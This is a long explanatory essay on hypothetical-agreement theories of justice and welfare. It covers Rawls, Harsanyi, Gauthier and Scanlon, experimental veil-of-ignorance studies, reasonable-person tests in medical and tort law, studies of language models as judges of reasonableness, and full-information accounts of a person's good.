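The parties have the same knowledge and aims each time, and they are rational in the ordinary sense. Only the choice rule changes. The third rule is also incomplete until someone sets its floor. A floor of 4 or less makes B eligible again, and a floor above 8 leaves only A.

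We can use the same table to check Harsanyi's claim that maximin treats the worst outcome as nearly certain. Suppose someone maximises expected welfare, gives the worst position a probability of p, and divides the rest equally between the other two. She will choose B if p is below about 0.47, C if it is between 0.47 and 0.67, and A if it is above 0.67. So she can choose A without being nearly certain of the worst position, but only if she thinks it at least twice as likely as the other two combined, and she has no grounds for that behind the veil.

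The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule between the two, which gives more weight to worse positions without ignoring the others. With weights of 5/9 for the worst position, 3/9 for the middle and 1/9 for the best, A scores 10, B about 9.7 and C about 10.2, so C wins without any floor. But *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* argues that Buchak's defence relies on an untenable version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption.

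### Bargaining with full knowledge

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that people who care only about their own ends have reason to accept moral limits, because they can produce more by cooperating than by acting alone. They bargain over what cooperation adds, and they know their own talents and wants because there is no veil of ignorance. What they can get depends partly on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

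The mathematician John Nash proposed a general solution to such problems in 1950. His rule selects the outcome that maximises the product of each person's gain in utility over the disagreement point. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: it leaves no available outcome that both people would prefer, it treats people in identical positions identically, it doesn't depend on the units in which we measure anyone's utility, and its answer stays the same if we remove options it would not have selected.

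In Gauthier's account of bargaining, each party first claims the most he could get without leaving the other worse off than if there were no agreement. His relative concession is the fraction of that possible gain that he gives up. Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would settle on the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two parties, this usually means equal relative concessions.

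Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ann's utility is the amount she receives, x. Ben's is the square root of the amount he receives, √(100 − x), so the first few units matter to him much more than the last few.

Nash's solution maximises x × √(100 − x). The product is largest when 2(100 − x) = x, which gives Ann about 66.7 and Ben 33.3.

Under Gauthier's rule, Ann's largest possible utility is 100, so her relative concession is 1 − x/100. Ben's largest possible utility is √100, or 10, so his relative concession is 1 − √(100 − x)/10. The two are equal when x/100 = √(100 − x)/10. If we write y for x/100, this becomes y² + y − 1 = 0, so y is about 0.618. Ann gets about 61.8 and Ben 38.2, and each gives up about 38% of their largest possible utility.

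If Ben's utility were like Ann's, either rule would give them 50 each. Ben does worse only because a small share already gives him much of what he wants. A poor person bargaining with a rich one is often in this position, and it is odd to think he deserves less because of it.

Now suppose that Ann would have 20 without an agreement, while Ben would still have nothing. Nash's solution maximises (x − 20) × √(100 − x), which raises Ann's share to about 73.3. Gauthier's rule raises it to about 69.4. The larger share may be fair if the 20 is what Ann's own garden produces. But if it is what she would take from Ben by force, she gets the larger share by threatening him.

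Rawls objected that bargaining theories give people what their threats can win them, which he said is not a conception of justice. Gauthier agreed that threats should not count, and required that nobody start the bargain with gains made by worsening another person's situation. He argued that this too is rational, since people would not willingly keep a bargain that rewarded earlier plunder. But a group strong enough to enforce the bargain may not need willing partners, and it seems to have no reason, apart from a moral one, to give up its advantage before bargaining. People with nothing to offer raise a similar problem, because nobody gains by cooperating with them. In Harsanyi's model, their welfare counts as much as anyone's.

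### What groups choose in the laboratory

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what a group of people would choose. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought this was because each had worked out the answer alone, so they put the question to real groups. Most groups had five students, at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. They learned about four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average with a floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. They discussed these for about twenty-five minutes on average and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned each person an income from a distribution that fitted the group's choice, and paid them accordingly.

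Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Ten chose to maximise the average income, and roughly three quarters chose to maximise the average with a floor on the lowest income. Seven groups failed to agree, all of them in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut off discussion early. The groups set different floors, which averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, slightly above the poverty level at the time, and $19,700 in Warsaw.

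These students chose something like society C. Many did not want anyone to go hungry, but they worried that a high floor would discourage work, and some hoped to be rich. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but this does not commit them to making the worst outcome as good as possible regardless of what they must give up.

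The results count more clearly against strict maximin than against Harsanyi. The groups chose among incomes, but Harsanyi's principle is about utility. Suppose the figures in the table above were incomes and that doubling a person's income always added the same amount to their utility. Society C would then have the highest average utility, although B has the highest average income. So a student who followed Harsanyi exactly might still have voted for something like C.

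Later experiments also found little support for the difference principle. Teng, Yang and Wang list several studies that required a unanimous decision and others that used individual choices or majority votes. They report that only 13.7% of the subjects in a 2010 experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch behaved as the difference principle requires, and only 9% in a 2005 experiment by Traub and colleagues.

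People may also still disagree about what is fair after reasoning behind the veil. In an experiment by Kurschilgen, described in UniDistance Suisse's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance before dividing money. They then behaved less selfishly, but their choices also became more polarised, because each person moved closer to their own ideal of fairness. Seeing their peers' choices did not reduce the effect. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had to talk until they agreed, which may explain part of their consensus.

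### The greater good or the worst-off

Two more recent groups of experiments seem to contradict each other. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) used moral dilemmas in which someone can save more people by sacrificing fewer. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, and said what they would want for purely selfish reasons. Pushing would raise their chance of living from one in six to five in six. When they then judged the ordinary version of the case, they were more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had skipped the exercise. The exercise had a similar effect in a medical dilemma, a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and a question about self-driving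 cars.

To test whether impartiality was responsible, the same researchers gave 735 people a version of the car case, in which a car can save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. One group imagined having a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, which is the impartial figure. The other group also reasoned about probabilities, but with a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. The first group was more likely to approve of swerving, so thinking about probabilities was not enough to produce the effect.

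In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked participants whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who had arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Participants in the veil condition first imagined that they had an equal chance of being either patient. In a study of 414 people and a replication with 1,276, this made participants more willing to save the younger patient. It also reversed the view of older participants, who had opposed doing so.

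Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that these findings support consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. But the dilemmas do not really test the greater good against concern for the worst-off. On the footbridge, the worst-off person dies whatever happens, so maximin gives no answer. Rawls also has a version of the rule for ties, which compares the second-worst positions, then the third-worst, and so on. The second-worst-off person lives if someone pushes the man and dies if nobody does, so this version also favours saving the five. With the ventilator, the shortest life ends at 25 if the older patient gets it and at 65 if the younger one does, so concern for the shortest life also favours the younger patient. Participants who approved of these choices could have been following either Harsanyi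 or Rawls.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) report five online studies with 2,508 participants in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Participants played a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of unequal quality, with help from an AI assistant. Each participant chose between two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the best fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others found out afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

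In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil of ignorance, but this estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). Two larger studies found smaller effects, with odds 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. An effect also appeared in a study where participants knew the other players were bots.

Participants then received a new field and said whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among participants who now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those in the veil group who had chosen to help the disadvantaged kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their positions. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%. Rawls expected people to stand by a choice made behind the veil. Most did so if they had chosen to help the disadvantaged, but most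 did not if they had chosen the largest harvest. The third study, in which participants played the game in real time, had a similar overall result, but the researchers had to leave 421 of its 707 participants out of that part of the analysis because their harvests did not match their assigned positions.

The available options probably explain much of the difference from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and neither was to maximise the average subject to a floor. Without option C in the table above, someone who insists on a floor of 7 has to choose A. So in their experiment, people who only wanted a safety net could look like followers of Rawls.

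The wording mattered too. In the fifth study, with 235 people, the researchers replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only the resulting harvests. The veil had no significant effect on people's choices. The first study was about the same size and found a large effect, so the small sample does little to explain the difference. The words "most disadvantaged" may have prompted people to think about fairness in a way that a bar chart did not.

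It is less clear whether people behind a veil are being fair or just cautious. *Biases in choices about fairness* notes that, behind the veil, saying that 2% of society lives in poverty is equivalent to saying that you have a 2% chance of living in poverty. The first sounds like a fact about inequality and the second like a personal risk. Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked participants a selfish question about their own chances. In the harvesting game, participants explained their choices in their own words. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk. But they gave these explanations after choosing, and fairness is a more flattering reason than caution. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and colleagues that found a closer connection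 with risk. People who favoured the worst-off when dividing money among strangers also tended to choose lotteries with the best minimum prize for themselves.

People show some concern for the worst-off even without a veil of ignorance. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, participants chose between harming one person and spreading a larger total harm across a group. They chose the group 59% of the time, and on average accepted 68 more seconds of total harm to avoid concentrating it on one person.

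### Choosing the rule on moral grounds

Rationality alone does not decide between A, B and C, but a contract theorist can reply that it doesn't need to. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls says that the conditions built into the original position are ones that "we do in fact accept", or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept. A theorist might defend the choice rule in the same way, as a moral view about how to decide when other people's lives are at stake. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) interprets the disagreement as one about morality rather than decision theory. On his reading, Rawls avoids probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assumes equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality. Harsanyi's footnote about giving everyone's interests the same weight fits this reading well.

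The reply fills the gap, but it gives up on deriving obligations from rationality alone. It may also make the agreement unnecessary. If the parties must use maximin because justice gives priority to the worst-off, then that priority already makes A just. Dworkin raises a similar problem for the veil. If principles that favour talented people are obviously unfair, we can reject them without imagining anyone ignorant of their talents. If they are not obviously unfair, then the veil does more than exclude unfair proposals. It also changes what is in the parties' interests, and real people who know their talents can ask why they should be held to the result.

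Harsanyi's argument is less vulnerable to this objection than it may seem. Giving everyone equal weight does not by itself favour B, because maximin also ignores who occupies which position. To get from impartiality to the highest average, Harsanyi has to say how a rational person would choose under risk, so his argument needs the imagined choice. But a single person makes that choice, and would choose the same way if there were nobody to agree with.

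In Gauthier's theory, the agreement clearly matters, because its terms depend on Ben's utility and on what Ann would have without a deal. But this means the terms also reflect any advantages the parties bring to the bargain, and excluding the unjust ones seems to require a moral judgment from outside it.

Rawls's agreement can explain something if its moral premises concern how people should choose and leave open what they will choose. The best example is his argument from the strains of commitment, which has the premise that people should not promise what they could not carry out. This premise does not specify how to distribute income. It might still exclude B, if life at 4 is too bad for a person living it to support the rules willingly. But it gives no reason to prefer A to C unless life at 8 is also too bad to accept. The better-off may feel a strain as well. Harsanyi points out that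 if the original position had been a real event, everyone except the worst-off could complain about an ancestor who voted to give the worst-off undue priority. The argument therefore supports a guaranteed minimum better than it supports maximin.

Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a floor too. *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* argues that if the veil is effective and robust, a judgment gains some support when most people behind the veil favour it. The preference for a floor is arguably robust, since it appeared in three countries with very different politics, whereas the effect in the harvesting game depended on how the researchers described the principles. But the groups set their floors at different heights, so we cannot tell from their agreement whether 8 is high enough.

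## The reasonable person in imagined agreements

Rawls built moral premises into the situation in which his parties choose, while other theorists build them into the parties by imagining that everyone involved is reasonable. In *Clicking Through Consent*, Wright describes hypothetical consent to a government roughly as what people would agree to if they were reasonable, well informed and fair-minded. Like Dworkin, he doesn't count this as real consent.

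Theorists imagine agreements between reasonable people because real people may refuse a fair rule when they are stubborn, have the facts wrong or want more than their share. If everyone has to agree, any one of them can block the rule. Usually nobody knows what they would all say, and Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, doubts that there are any principles everyone would accept at the same time.

Real people can also agree too readily. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon worries about self-sacrificing people who, for the sake of others, accept principles that are very bad for themselves. If their acceptance were enough to justify those principles, it would be right to treat them badly.

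### Rational and reasonable

A rational person, in the usual sense, is good at pursuing her own ends, while a reasonable person is willing to accept fair terms and keep to them as long as others do. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon illustrates the difference with a negotiation over water rights. One landowner controls most of the local supply, doesn't need anyone's cooperation and has a bad temper. It would be reasonable for his neighbours to insist on a minimum supply for everyone, and unreasonable for him to refuse. But it might not be rational for them to insist, since he could take offence and leave nearly everybody worse off.

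In Gauthier's theory, the landowner's strength would affect the terms unless he had gained it by making others worse off. In Scanlon's theory, that strength gives him no grounds to object to a fair share for the others. Scanlon does not need a veil of ignorance to exclude it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, the people in his theory know their own circumstances, but they want to be able to justify to everyone else what they do.

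### Reasonable rejection step by step

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. He asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they would accept, because a self-sacrificing person may accept a principle that they could reasonably reject.

1. Take a principle that would permit the act, along with the other principles that could govern the same situation.
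2. Imagine that people generally adopted each principle, and work out what life would be like for people in each position.
3. List the objections that each person would have to each principle.
4. Find the strongest objection to each principle, and compare these objections in pairs.
5. If the strongest objection to the first principle is stronger than the strongest objection to some alternative, it is reasonable to reject the first principle.

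The third step has strict limits. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026), which uses the theory to design a decision procedure for household robots, summarises them as a requirement that objections be personal, individual and generic. People can object only to effects on someone's life, they cannot add their complaints together, and they must appeal to reasons that anyone in their position would have, such as avoiding injury or keeping control of their own body. The last limit replaces the actual person with a reasonable one by leaving out her particular tastes and aims.

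Scanlon illustrates this with a case in which millions of people are watching the World Cup final when equipment in the transmitter room falls on a man named Jones and gives him extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Jones objects to a principle of continuing the broadcast because he would be in agony until the match ended. Each viewer objects to a principle of interrupting it because she would miss fifteen minutes of football. His objection is much stronger than any single viewer's, so he can reasonably reject the first principle and nobody can reasonably reject the second. The broadcaster should therefore stop the transmission, however many people are watching. A utilitarian who added up the viewers' enjoyment would leave Jones where he is if the audience was large enough.

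Nobody has to ask Jones or the viewers anything. The result is the same even if a viewer would angrily refuse to miss a minute, and even though Jones is too modest to complain.

The ban on adding up objections is harder to accept when the harms are closer in severity. If we can save either one person from death or a million people from blindness, the person who would die has the strongest single objection. Scanlon replies that death and blindness fall into the same broad category of seriousness, and that within a category the larger number can break the tie. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works.

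The answer can also depend on when we imagine people objecting. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed, so about a thousand will die. If we imagine the objections afterwards, the strongest comes from a child who died, so we should choose the first vaccine. If we imagine them beforehand, every child would prefer a tiny risk of death to certain paralysis, so we should choose the second. Suikkanen says that most people favour the second, but imagining objections beforehand gives a much worse result in other cases. For example, people might accept a policy of forcing a few randomly chosen patients into painful medical experiments, if each person's chance of being chosen was small enough and the benefits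 were large.

### The charge of circularity

Critics say that deciding what is "reasonable" already requires a moral judgment. They argue that anyone can reasonably reject a principle because it permits wrong acts. If so, we have to know which acts are wrong before we can use the test, and then we don't need it.

Scanlon replies that no one can object at the third step that "it would be wrong". Jones's objection is that he is in agony. We conclude that leaving him there is wrong only after comparing his agony with what the viewers would lose, so wrongness can't be one of the things we compare.

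This answers the simplest form of the charge, but some objections are about fairness, which is harder to separate from moral verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rule that lets members of a privileged racial group walk on the grass while everyone else keeps off. The grass can survive a few walkers, so the rule leaves the others no worse off than a complete ban would. The contractualist says they can still object, because the rule makes race a reason for privilege. Their objection is about how the rule treats them and is not yet a judgment that the rule is wrong.

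Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, thinks that weighing objections to a principle still requires moral judgment. His example is harmless free riding, in which someone ignores a rule because enough other people are following it. Scanlon says we can reject principles that allow this because they are unfair. But some unfairness is too minor to be worth forbidding. So Scanlon must mean that free riding is unfair enough for us to require one another not to do it, and Adams finds this hard to distinguish from judging that it is wrong. Scanlon calls reasonableness "an idea with moral content" and admits that this invites the charge of circularity. He could avoid the charge by counting only losses of well-being as objections, but he thinks morality is too complex for that.

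How much this matters depends on what the theory is for. Adams accepts that a method for deciding which acts are wrong may rely on moral judgments, and he expects Scanlon's method to lead to good decisions in most cases. He doubts that it can explain what wrongness is, which was Scanlon's larger ambition. Suikkanen notes that in 2004 Scanlon said he should not have described his theory as an account of the property of wrongness. As a method, the test is most useful in cases like Jones's, where people who disagree about morality can still agree that agony is worse than missing some football. It is less useful when they disagree about what is fair, since they will probably also disagree about which objections are strong.

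### The reasonable patient

Courts also replace the actual person with a reasonable one, and in medical cases this can decide who wins. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a nineteen-year-old agreed to back surgery, but his surgeon had not mentioned a risk of paralysis of about 1%. The day after the operation, the patient fell from his hospital bed, lost the use of his legs for a time and never fully recovered. A patient who sues over an undisclosed risk usually has to show that he would have refused the treatment if the doctor had told him about it.

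An injured patient will naturally say that he would have refused treatment if properly warned, and may sincerely believe it. The US appeals court in *Canterbury* thought such an answer was little more than a guess, influenced by the fact that the harm had happened. It therefore asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if given a proper warning. The patient's testimony could count as evidence but could not settle the question.

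Other courts ask what the particular patient would have decided. Oklahoma's Supreme Court chose that test in *Scott v. Bradford* (1979) because, under the reasonable-person test, a patient who would have refused treatment that a reasonable person would have accepted has no remedy for losing the choice.

Suppose a surgeon removes a benign lump from a woman's thyroid because it makes swallowing uncomfortable. He does not tell her that the operation leaves about one patient in a hundred permanently hoarse, and this happens to her. Most people would have accepted the risk, but she sings in an amateur choir, cares about little else, and would rather have lived with the lump. She wins her case if the court asks what she would have decided, but loses if it asks what a prudent person with such a lump would have decided, even if everyone believes she would have refused.

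The second result depends on what "in the patient's position" includes. If it covers only her medical condition, the prudent person has the operation. If it also covers her love of singing, the prudent person might well refuse. If it covers everything about her, the two tests give the same answer unless she would have decided imprudently. In *Arndt v. Smith* (1997), Canada's Supreme Court took a middle course, giving the imagined patient the real patient's reasonable beliefs, fears and desires, but not fears unrelated to the actual risks. The singer would probably win under this test, but a patient who would have refused because the operation fell on an unlucky date would not. A judge still has to decide which fears are reasonable, much as a doctor who relies on what a patient would want "if she were rational" has to decide whether the patient's religion counts.

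The prudent-person test protects doctors from convenient hindsight, but it does so by making some true answers irrelevant. A court could instead look for evidence from before the operation, such as the singer having turned down an earlier treatment that threatened her voice. This would not help a patient who left no such evidence, but it would at least address the *Canterbury* court's worry about hindsight.

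What the doctor has to say beforehand is a separate question. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the patient was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician knew of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, but did not tell her. They did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must warn of a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The singer's surgeon might not have to mention hoarseness to every patient, but he would have to mention it to her once she told him about the choir.

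The obstetrician had explained that she did not routinely discuss the risk because most women would then ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interest. So she withheld the choice from her patient because she had a good idea of what the patient would choose. The judges used the same prediction against the health board, concluding that Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean, which would have prevented the injury.

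### Whose outlook the reasonable person has

Judges and jurors have to imagine the reasonable person, and the legal scholar Mayo Moran observes that the result often resembles the judge. Her book *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003) examines this problem in tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. In *McHale v Watson* (1966), a twelve-year-old boy threw a sharpened metal rod at a post and hit a nine-year-old girl in the eye. Australia's High Court compared him with an ordinary boy of his age and found that he had not been negligent. Moran argues that courts have often excused dangerous play by boys as natural while expecting girls to be more careful. But they held adults with intellectual disabilities to the ordinary standard, even when the adults could not meet it.

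Moran attributes this to the way "reasonable" mixes what people ordinarily do with what they ought to do. If judges think recklessness is normal in boys, they start to see it as acceptable too. Her work builds on a feminist criticism of the "reasonable man", whose reactions courts had used to judge matters such as sexual harassment and self-defence. Some courts responded by asking about a reasonable woman instead, but the philosopher Susan Dimock argues that this still generalises too much. Moran would keep a common standard but base it on whether someone showed enough concern for other people's interests, not whether their behaviour was normal.

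The traditional defence of a common standard goes back to *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a farmer's badly built haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted according to his own best judgment. The judges replied that a standard set by each person's judgment would vary from person to person, and nobody could rely on it. A common standard also gives judges fewer chances to make allowances for people they find sympathetic. *McHale* partly supports this defence, since the court decided the case by relaxing the adult standard for a boy. But a common standard limits bias only if its content is fair. If it reflects how one group behaves, applying it to everyone makes the bias more consistent.

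The same worry applies to Scanlon's generic reasons. Whoever lists the reasons anyone in a certain position would have is likely to start with the ones that seem obvious to them.

### Asking language models what is reasonable

Some scholars have tried to check these impressions by surveying large numbers of people. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tests whether AI language models could do this more cheaply. Arbel's leading example is a lawsuit over a Pepsi advertisement that jokingly offered a fighter jet in exchange for points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously, but she had no easy way to find out what the advertisement's teenage audience would think.

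Arbel repeated three published experiments with eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected nearly 10,000 judgments. In the main versions, he told the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education. Each session started with no memory of the others, so a model could not adjust its answers to fit those it gave under a different condition. In the first two experiments, he mainly tested whether changing the story moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

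The first experiment was about negligence. People had rated someone who skipped a precaution about 5 points more negligent, on a 21-point scale, if 90% of others took it than if 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. This is surprising because legal textbooks emphasise costs and benefits over custom. Custom also had the larger effect on the models' judgments, but both effects were larger than in people, at 9.7 and 4.4 points.

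In the second experiment, on consent, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other, about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they rated his consent as fuller in that version, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.7. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern in their consent ratings, but the averages were much lower, at 2.4 and 2.1.

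In the third experiment, a seller promises that there are no fees, but the customer then finds a $2.99 fee in the fine print. Both ordinary people and legally trained respondents had thought a court was likely to enforce the fee, given lower ratings for the customer's consent to it, and considered it unfair. All eight models' ratings followed the same order. Five models were closer to the ordinary people and three to the legally trained respondents, a split that could easily be due to chance.

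Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. Even their ability to identify what matters is uncertain, because the experiments he repeated had already appeared in law journals. A model trained on them could have learned which way the answers should move. Keeping the sessions separate would not prevent this, and Arbel acknowledges that he cannot completely rule it out. He also warns that models are biased towards majority views and may reflect attitudes that have since changed. A court applying the *Canterbury* test could at most use a model to estimate what most patients would choose, and would still have to decide whether that choice was prudent.

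A larger comparison found clearer problems. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions. About half the people gave reasonable amounts, and the rest gave ideal ones. The models did not play characters. Their answers generally fell within the human range but varied much less. The median person thought it reasonable to detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. People thought a car manufacturer should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5%.

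Patel and colleagues suggest that models lean towards governments and companies, but some of the answers may come from legal rules the models learned. Ninety days is also the standard period for carrying out deportations under US immigration law. Most models' answer for how much notice a landlord should give before entering was 24 hours, which is the rule in several US states. If so, these models gave legal rules when the researchers wanted ordinary judgment, which is the opposite of what Arbel found.

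Across the 25 questions, the models' answers were also more like those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with a university degree. The differences were small, and strong effects on single questions were rare, but the pattern appeared in models from every company tested. Many judges fit the same description, so a judge who consulted a model to get beyond her own outlook might get an answer that matches hers because it reflects the views of people like her.

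## What a person would want with full information

The choir singer lost under the prudent-person test because the court replaced her priorities with more common ones. Full-information theories keep a person's own priorities, but hold that what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, could imagine them vividly and made no mistakes in reasoning. A surgeon who relied on such a theory would ask whether the singer would still want the lump removed if she knew exactly what it would be like to be hoarse for life.

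The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who ranked pleasures by the preferences of people who had tried both. Henry Sidgwick suggested in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that if we define a person's good by her desires, we should use the desires she would have with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting each thing would be like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel counts Harsanyi, Rawls and Gauthier among the later philosophers who developed or endorsed such accounts, although they differed on what people would agree to together.

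### From present desires to informed ones

Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that the marriage would be unhappy. A theorist would work out what she would want with full information roughly as follows.

1. Start with all her present desires. Suppose she wants this man, but also wants a calm home and a career in another city.
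2. Add the facts, such as how he behaves under stress and what her life would be like without him.
3. Make the facts vivid. She may already accept that they would argue about money, but be unmoved until she imagines doing it every Sunday for ten years.
4. Correct her reasoning. She may be ignoring evidence, or her preferences may run in a circle, so that she would rather marry him than stay single, stay single than move away, and move away than marry him.
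5. Ask what she wants now.

Nobody tells her what to care about during these steps. If she no longer wants to marry him, it is because she cares about a calm home and now knows she would not have one. A woman who enjoyed quarrels might still marry him. On this theory, then, people can be wrong about their own good without being judged by someone else's values. But the steps leave a lot open, and defenders of the theory have filled in the details differently.

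### Observers, therapy and advisers

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) is about moral judgment, not about what is good for one person. Roughly, an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or attachments, and is consistent but otherwise normal. If it already knew which acts were right, its approval would only reflect that knowledge, and the theory would be circular. The observer is not an improved version of any particular person, so it would consider the singer's love of music alongside everyone else's interests.

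Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes testing an actual person's desires through what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child. While he feels the aversion, he repeatedly goes over the fact that most dogs are harmless. Brandt counts a desire or aversion as irrational if it fades under this process and rational if it persists, whatever its content.

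Brandt meant to keep the test close to real psychology. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as saying that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it", and objects that what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical. The test also counts a desire as rational if it is stubborn enough. Enoch's needle-phobic patient may have a fear that no amount of information would diminish. Brandt would then have to call the fear rational, though the patient himself wishes he could get rid of it.

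In his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton treats the improved person as an adviser. He imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with flawless reasoning about means and ends, and calls the improved version A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

Michael Smith also uses an adviser in *The Moral Problem* (1994), but to explain what a person has reason to do rather than what is good for her. His adviser has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires coherent and unified, which may mean giving up some ultimate aims and acquiring others. Smith thinks that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If so, we can consult anyone's adviser, provided that the adviser knows the person's situation.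 But if reasoning well leads different people to different conclusions, we still have to ask what this particular person would want.

### How an adviser avoids the conditional fallacy

A fully informed patient does not need a doctor's explanation. A theory based on what she would want for herself in that state would therefore imply that explanations do not benefit the actual patient. Judging what someone needs by imagining a change that removes the need is a mistake philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

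Railton designs his adviser, A+, to avoid this problem. A+ wants no more information for himself because he already has all of it. But he treats A's ignorance as part of A's situation, so he may very much want A to have more.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear liquids would help and how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Taking all this into account, he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

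Smith makes the same point with a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player tried to do that, he would lose control and hit his opponent, so his adviser would tell him to leave the court. Good advice allows for his temper, because copying an ideal person can be dangerous for someone who lacks that person's self-control.

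Railton concedes that the adviser, A+, may be unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A, and compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures. In a 1994 article, Sobel suggested that someone who had known far richer lives might regard his ordinary self as we might regard the prospect of severe brain damage, and think that he would be better off dead, yet it would be strange to conclude from this that death is good for A.

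It is also unclear how much the advice adds to the facts behind it. Railton says that Lonnie's interest in clear liquids consists in facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available. These facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear liquids, but the recommendation does not explain the interest. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed physicist who judges that a radioactive decay event has a probability of one fifth. The physicist is right, but the probability is one fifth because of the laws of physics, not because of the physicist's opinion. On this view, hypothetical advice is a sign of what is good for Lonnie. A friend who brings him water can appeal directly to his dehydration, much as critics of hypothetical consent say that doctors can appeal directly to the patient's wish to live.

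### Whether one mind could know enough

Several philosophers doubt that full information makes sense even in theory. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, attacks the idea of an ideally vivid representation. People can represent the same facts in words, pictures, figures or stories, and each may move them differently. If a woman is deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger, a film of the operation might put her off, while a film of the recipient playing with his children might persuade her. Both films are accurate and vivid. Brandt needs a way of presenting the facts that has no influence of its own, and there doesn't seem to be one.

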